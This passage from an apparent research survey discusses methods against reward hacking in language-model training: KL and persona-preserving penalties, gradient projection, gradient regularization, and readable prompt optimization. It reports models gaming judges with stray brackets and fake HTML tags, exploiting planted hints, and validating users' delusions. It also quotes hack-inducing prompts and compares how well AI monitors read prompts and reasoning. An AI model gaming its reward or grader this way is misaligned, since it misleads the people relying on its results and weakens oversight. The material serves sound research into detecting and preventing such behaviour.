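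GCPO compares the model's next-token probabilities for the original question with those for the same question plus a request for a wrong answer. Tokens where the two differ most get the most credit or blame for the final result. On a visual mathematics test, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 84.1%, compared with 76.5% for a variant of GRPO that weights all tokens equally.

GCPO computes the contrast between prompts from the model as it trains, and does not penalize the model for losing that contrast. Its results show that such a contrast can be useful during reinforcement learning in language models, but they do not show that preserving one would prevent reward hacking.

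Li and colleagues also note that image generators learn to work without a prompt because developers remove it from some training examples, but instruction-tuned language models are designed to always receive one. In their tests on another set of math problems, accuracy was 76.9% when the contrast used no prompt and 83.1% when it used the request for a wrong answer. A language version of CCR would therefore need a carefully chosen second prompt.

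Preserving the difference between behavior with and without a prompt also doesn't preserve the behavior itself. In the running example, an honesty prompt raises the correction rate from 39.9% to 88%, a log-ratio of 0.79. If reinforcement learning cut these rates to 20% and 44%, the model would be half as likely to correct a user with or without the prompt. The log-ratio would still be 0.79, so a penalty on changes in the log-ratio would not detect this loss. Detecting it would take a penalty on changes in behavior under the default prompt.

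### A constraint taken from clean training

A developer can also decide what to preserve by watching how the model learns when there is nothing to exploit. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) call their version trusted-direction projection in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, which they presented at a workshop as a preliminary study.

The method first fine-tunes the model for a few steps on clean examples and records how each weight matrix changes. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into components ordered by size, gives the main directions of that change. During reinforcement learning, the method projects every gradient onto those directions and discards the rest of the gradient. It also gives more weight to the directions that mattered most in clean training.

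If the only trusted direction were (1, 0), the method would change a gradient of (−0.5, 3) to (−0.5, 0). This removes the large unrelated component but keeps the one that points backward along the trusted direction. The method therefore restricts training to trusted directions, but training can still move along them the opposite way from clean training.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems with a loophole in the prompt, then measured its true reward on problems without the loophole. All runs included the usual KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. The rank is the number of trusted directions per matrix.

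| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients regardless of their direction. Here it only delayed the collapse, while projection kept the true reward above 0.5 for both passes. With one trusted direction, the model didn't fully exploit the loophole within 400 steps. With five or ten directions, it had more freedom to learn, but the researchers describe it as free of hacking only up to about step 200.

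Clean training gives more specific information than a default prompt because it shows how the weights change as the model learns the intended task. But the developer needs examples without the flaw, and these may be hard to collect if nobody has noticed the flaw. The persona-preserving penalty needs only the original model and some questions.

### Effects on learning the developer wants

None of these methods can distinguish good changes from bad ones. In the fine-tuning experiments, the persona-preserving penalty confined goblins and reward hacking to their training prompt, and it would presumably have confined honesty too. A developer who wants a trait trained under one prompt to appear under all prompts should not use this penalty under the default prompt.

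The coding experiment is more encouraging. With the penalty, accuracy rose by 5.4 points under the helpful-assistant prompt and 5.6 points under the prompt that forbade hacking, although the model was trained with neither prompt. Without a system prompt, where the penalty applied directly, accuracy rose by only 1.8 points. This gain is about three problems and could be chance, but ordinary training produced no gain in the same condition.

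These gains required the model to do more often what it could already do. A wanted behavior that the original model showed once in 10,000 responses would face the same penalty as an equally rare exploit. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem with an ordinary KL penalty, which suppressed emergent misalignment but made it much harder for the model to learn harmless tasks that differed from its usual behavior.

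How well a penalty works also depends heavily on which questions it covers. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of limiting unwanted generalization and found a consistent trade-off between capability and alignment. A simple KL penalty on examples related to alignment did better than more sophisticated methods. Riché and colleagues applied their KL penalty to neutral questions, and it had the worst results overall across nine setups. A penalty may protect a behavior well only if its questions bring that behavior out.

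The experiments on language models are too small to settle how often these drawbacks matter. The persona-preserving results in reinforcement learning come from one 4-billion-parameter model, one exploit and runs of 200 updates. The fall in hacking from about 50% to almost zero is too large to be chance, but it happened in a model that never used the exploit before training. A more capable model might find a similar exploit in its first few attempts. If it already exploited graders without a system prompt, the penalty would help preserve that behavior too.

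## What further optimization does to a prompt-based specification

A developer who trains on a prompt's effect must also decide how much to train. More training is fairly safe when the objective is to match the prompted model. It is riskier when the objective is to maximize a reward computed from the prompt. Adding a penalty for changes in behavior helps only with the behavior the penalty measures.

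### Matching, maximizing and constraining

A matching loss is lowest when the student agrees with the prompted teacher, so extra training can bring the student closer to the teacher but does not push it past the teacher's behavior. In the running example, the ideal student lectures 2% of the time, as the teacher does, however long training continues.

In cases the prompt's author never considered, this student should do what the prompted model would have done, so the developer can preview its behavior by running the prompted model. But a low loss on the training questions doesn't guarantee that the two models will agree on other questions, as the overcautious Gemma student showed.

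The stopping point also moves if the teacher's prompt changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flux-OPD*, rewrote the teacher's context during training, using lessons from the student's recent attempts. The loss jumped after each rewrite. On a task of writing prompts for video generators, matching this changing teacher lowered a 4-billion-parameter student's average score from 79.5 to 75.4. The researchers got better results, 79.9, by starting from the teacher without context and adding only part of the context's effect:

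target ∝ unprompted × (prompted ÷ unprompted)^λ, with λ between 0 and 1

Here "prompted" is the geometric mean over several contexts, and λ shrinks where the contexts disagree. Since λ never exceeds 1, the target never amplifies the shift.

A reward computed from a prompt has no such built-in limit. Training with a fixed-weight KL penalty still has an optimum, but that optimum is the prompted model only if the penalty and the reward have equal weight. The table extends the earlier example with the average log-ratio reward and the distance from the original model.

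| Penalty weight b | KL from the unprompted model | Average reward | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | −0.76 | 39.9% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 88.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 91.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 82.3% |
| 0.25 | 6.36 | 2.87 | 5.6% |

The reward rises in every row, but corrections peak at about 91% and then collapse. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Testing the prompt beforehand wouldn't help much either, because the final model mostly does something the prompted model did 2% of the time. In unforeseen cases, maximizing the reward favors the response with the largest ratio, even if the prompt's author would have found it absurd.

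A penalty on change restrains a model that is learning from some other reward, but it doesn't give the model a goal. It applies only to the prompts and responses where the developer computes it, and even there a large enough reward can outweigh it. With the usual KL penalty at weight β, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by e^(1/β) at the optimum. At a weight of 0.05, that factor is about 485 million, so an exploit that scores a full point higher than honest work would eventually become more likely than honest work, even if the original model almost never used it.

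The persona-preserving penalty kept hacking rare even under prompts it didn't cover, but longer training would give the model more chances to find the exploit. In a case nobody foresaw, a penalty at best keeps the original model's behavior, including any flaws.

### Evidence from learned rewards

Most measurements of over-optimization come from reward models trained on preference data. These reward models are only similar to rewards computed from a prompt, but the measurements show the same pattern as the table.

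Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized against a proxy, and checked the result with the gold model. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed a simple formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

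gold reward = d × (a − c × log d)

The constants a and c depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(a/c − 1). If a were 1 and c were 0.5, it would peak at 7.4 nats and return to its starting value at about 55 nats.

Methods such as DPO still have this problem, even though they don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the same formula fit these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d fit about as well. This matters for DLMA, which combines DPO with scores from opposing prompts.

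Later findings collected in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggest that better evaluators help only partly. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last. Judges that reason before scoring do better on validation data, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a model trains against them. Quality also rises and then falls when a developer picks the highest-scoring of many responses without training the model.

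Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. Their answer is roughly:

achievable gain ∝ √(smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence allowed from the starting model. The reasoning treats training as picking a good response from a large pool whose true rewards are normally distributed. The best of N independent draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest, so the data limit how good the chosen response can be. The KL budget similarly limits how strongly the model can favor that response.

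They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A hundred times as much data justifies only about 4.6 more nats of divergence, and going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 25%.

Even this modest gain is doubtful for prompt-derived rewards. The theory assumes that the comparisons, though noisy, reflect the true reward. In RLCD, they reflect which prompt produced each response, so if the contrast between the prompts gives lectures too much reward, more data won't correct the error.

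### Gradient regularization

One remedy tries to steer training toward places where the reward is accurate, without keeping the model close to where it started. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the reward. If adding a few brackets to an answer makes its score jump, the jump is probably the evaluator's mistake, because the true quality has barely changed. They therefore maximize:

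average reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)²

The gradient here is taken with respect to the weights, and it is larger where the slope is steeper. Computing the penalty exactly would take a lot of compute, so the researchers instead shift the weights slightly along the gradient, compute the gradient again and use the difference. In one of their experiments, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

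The most relevant tests for prompt-based training used a language model as the judge. The judge's prompt contained a math problem, the correct answer, the model's response and instructions to score correctness from 1 to 5. This prompt defined the reward, although the reward was a score and not a prompt-induced shift. The last row of the table uses a reward model trained on preferences instead of a prompted judge.

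| Task and model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math with a judge, 0.5B: accuracy | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Math with a judge, 1.5B: accuracy | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| General requests, 3B: win rate | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

Training against the judge without a penalty nearly destroyed the 1.5-billion-parameter model's ability to do the task, on which it had scored 37.5% before training. In the 0.5-billion-parameter runs, the model learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The gradient grew as the hacking began, so a growing gradient could serve as a warning.

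Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favor a reward peak that is broad but wrong, and a prompt-derived reward might well have one. For example, if an honesty prompt raises the probability of every kind of lecture, small changes to a lecture won't lower its score, so the peak won't look suspicious.

### Whether trained dispositions survive later training

Training a student to match a prompted model has a stopping point only while the matching loss is in use. If the developer later trains the student on something else, the distillation does nothing to protect what the student learned. The best evidence on how well such dispositions last comes from training on documents about a constitution, which is related to distilling a prompt but not the same.

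In the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air was trained on 190 million tokens about the fair-allocation charter and followed it in 90% of conflicts with profit. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favored profit, and charter-following fell to 13%. In the opposite test, making 2% of the examples favor the charter cut profit-seeking from 92% to 46% in a model trained on documents about profit.

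The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so the 164 were the only evidence in the fine-tuning data about which motive was right, and all of them supported the same one. Real post-training data would rarely be so one-sided. But when the researchers included equal numbers of examples for each motive, both motives still weakened. Across models of 12 to 110 billion parameters, the mix of fine-tuning examples mattered more than the number of documents the model had been trained on.

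Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. It now followed the charter 13% of the time, but it could still recite the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. It had also begun to follow the charter less when doing so meant giving up more.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without contrary examples. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous task, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. In a version with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit anyway. Most of these results come from one training run per setting.

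OpenAI tested persistence at a larger scale, on a model similar to o4-mini. The documents were 230,000 stories and articles about AIs that behave well or badly. After reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on math and code, models trained on the two kinds of document still gave different answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In realistic chats, the two models scored about the same on most tests, and on agentic tasks neither differed significantly from a model trained without the documents. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so a full production pipeline might preserve more or less of that effect.

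Other results are more favorable. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that positive writing about AI in the pretraining data still improved behavior after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Most of the benefit came from the last 10% of pretraining. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on text about different specifications, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values, depending on the specification. Baines and colleagues also note that the effects of the constitution documents in *Teaching Claude Why* persisted through later reinforcement learning.

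A disposition seems to last when later training supports it or is neutral toward it, and to give way when later training rewards something else. A developer who distills a prompt should therefore do so late in training, or keep the matching loss running during later training, and should test the behavior again at the end.

### Optimizing the prompt first

A developer can also apply the optimization to the prompt and leave the weights alone. The result is a text that people can read and edit before anyone uses it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested whether such a text would reveal reward hacking. They used a search method called GEPA, which repeats four steps:

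1. GEPA picks a system prompt from a pool that starts with a single one.
2. A model answers a small batch of tasks with that prompt, and each answer gets a reward.
3. A stronger model reads the prompt, the answers and the rewards, then writes a revised prompt.
4. If the revision earns more on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a validation set and adds it to the pool.

GEPA picks its next candidate from the prompts that did best on at least one validation task, so it can keep unusual strategies even if their average score is low. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest average score.

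The researchers built three tasks with flawed rewards for Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a black square beside it, and the model earned reward by following the hint. In the second, users described delusional ideas, and the reward favored agreement only if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. The third asked the model for a chain of words in which each neighboring pair belongs to a set phrase, then for a harsh critique of its own answer. Since the grader read the critique, honest criticism could lower the score. The table shows the highest-scoring prompt for each task, using the black-square version of the first.

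| Task | Reward optimized | Intended reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100% |
| Delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The prompts described these behaviors explicitly. The first required the model to choose any option with a black square and included the line "This rule overrides all facts, logic, and Question text." The second divided users into "The Believer", who was to receive enthusiastic validation, and "The Skeptic", who was to receive scientific explanations. The third required the model to declare every link valid and never express doubt.

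Among models that hacked often, an AI monitor that read the prompt caught the hack more consistently than one that read the reasoning of a model trained by reinforcement learning. In the second task, the trained model's reasoning rarely explained why it agreed with some users and corrected others. However, all the hacks were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, and monitoring the reasoning works worst for such hacks. In most runs, the researchers also asked the stronger model to look for hacks because it seemed reluctant to suggest them. A further comparison suggests that even without that request, the prompts were easier to monitor than the reasoning.

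The researchers then had a language model, standing in for a human editor, edit the prompts to remove a hack they specified. The edited prompts scored lower on the flawed reward and higher on the intended reward, and they led to less hacking.

The examples also show that the edited prompts would still need a lot of careful editing. One edited word-chain prompt no longer suppressed criticism, but it kept the advice to link "aircraft" to "completion" through "the". "The aircraft" isn't really a set phrase, so this looks like a second exploit that the editor hadn't been told about. An edited prompt for the second task required the model to deny any scientific evidence whenever a user raises a "metaphysical, spiritual, paranoid, or existential" question. That works in a test where every user has a delusional idea, but it would be a poor way to answer someone who asks what makes life meaningful.

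Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model responses as searching over prompts. But in two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved. Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by showing responses from a model already trained by reinforcement learning to the prompt writer. This method also gives developers a way to describe in words what the trained model has learned.

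### Distilling the optimized text

A single prompt has limited space, and different tasks need different advice. A developer could therefore search for a high-scoring prompt for each task, have a person read and correct it, and distill the corrected version into the weights before starting the next task. In this alternative to reinforcement learning on task scores, only the prompt is optimized for score, and a person can veto it. The weights change only to match a teacher whose instructions are known. Adding the task's reward during distillation would remove much of this advantage.

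*P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines prompt search with weight updates for a different reason. GRPO provides no learning signal on a math problem if all the sampled answers are wrong, because they all get the same reward. P2O labels a problem hard if at most one of six answers is right. After each pass through the data, it uses GEPA to find prompts that help with the hard problems. The model answers those problems with the prompts, and is then trained on the answers as if it had seen only the problem.

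The researchers call this context distillation, but it optimizes the reward for each answer rather than matching the prompted model's probabilities. It is closer to recontextualization, in that the model generates answers with a helpful prompt and trains on them without one. Optimization can also continue past the prompted model's behavior.

After training on 5,000 problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 63.0% on six math benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained using GRPO with the same number of sampled answers. In an ablation on other data, keeping the prompt during the update instead of removing it first lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 55.6%, below the 60.5% of ordinary GRPO, because the model came to depend on text it wouldn't have later.

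In training with Qwen3-4B, prompts written by the original model led to higher accuracy on all four datasets than prompts from Kimi-K2, a stronger model. In the case that Lu and colleagues examined closely, Kimi-K2's prompts had scored higher on the development problems, so a prompt's own score does not reliably predict how well a student will learn from it.

P2O also drops tokens whose probability changes too much when the prompt is removed, keeping only those whose probability ratio is between 0.01 and 10. Without this filter, one run collapsed late in training. A much tighter range of 0.8 to 1.2 lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 61.3% with no filter to 58.3%, probably because it discarded much of what the prompts had contributed.

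The search in P2O produces about 40 prompts per round, and nobody has to read them. P2O shows that prompts found by search can improve the weights, but it doesn't test whether human review of those prompts makes the resulting model safer.

### What the text can leave out

An optimized prompt describes what had to change for the model to earn more reward, so it may omit misbehavior the model already had. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticized its own answers under any prompt, so adding an instruction against criticism would have done little to raise reward. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the prompt, even though a student distilled from that model would also have rarely criticized its own answers.

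Biddulph and Carroll also found a few prompts that caused hacking without describing it. Searches over individual tokens can even produce effective prompts that nobody can read. Shortening a prompt helps a reviewer see which instructions matter. One prompt for following hints shrank from 742 characters to 208, while its reward fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. But shortening can't reveal an effect that the prompt's words don't describe.

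Distillation then adds another way for the model's behavior to differ from the prompt. The student learns from the teacher's responses, so editing the prompt changes the student only if the developer also generates new responses with the edited version. Filtering the old responses may not be enough, since GPT-4o-mini learned to hack from honest solutions that it had written under a prompt encouraging hacks. Reading the prompt can catch a bad instruction before training, but developers still need to test the student to find out what it learned.
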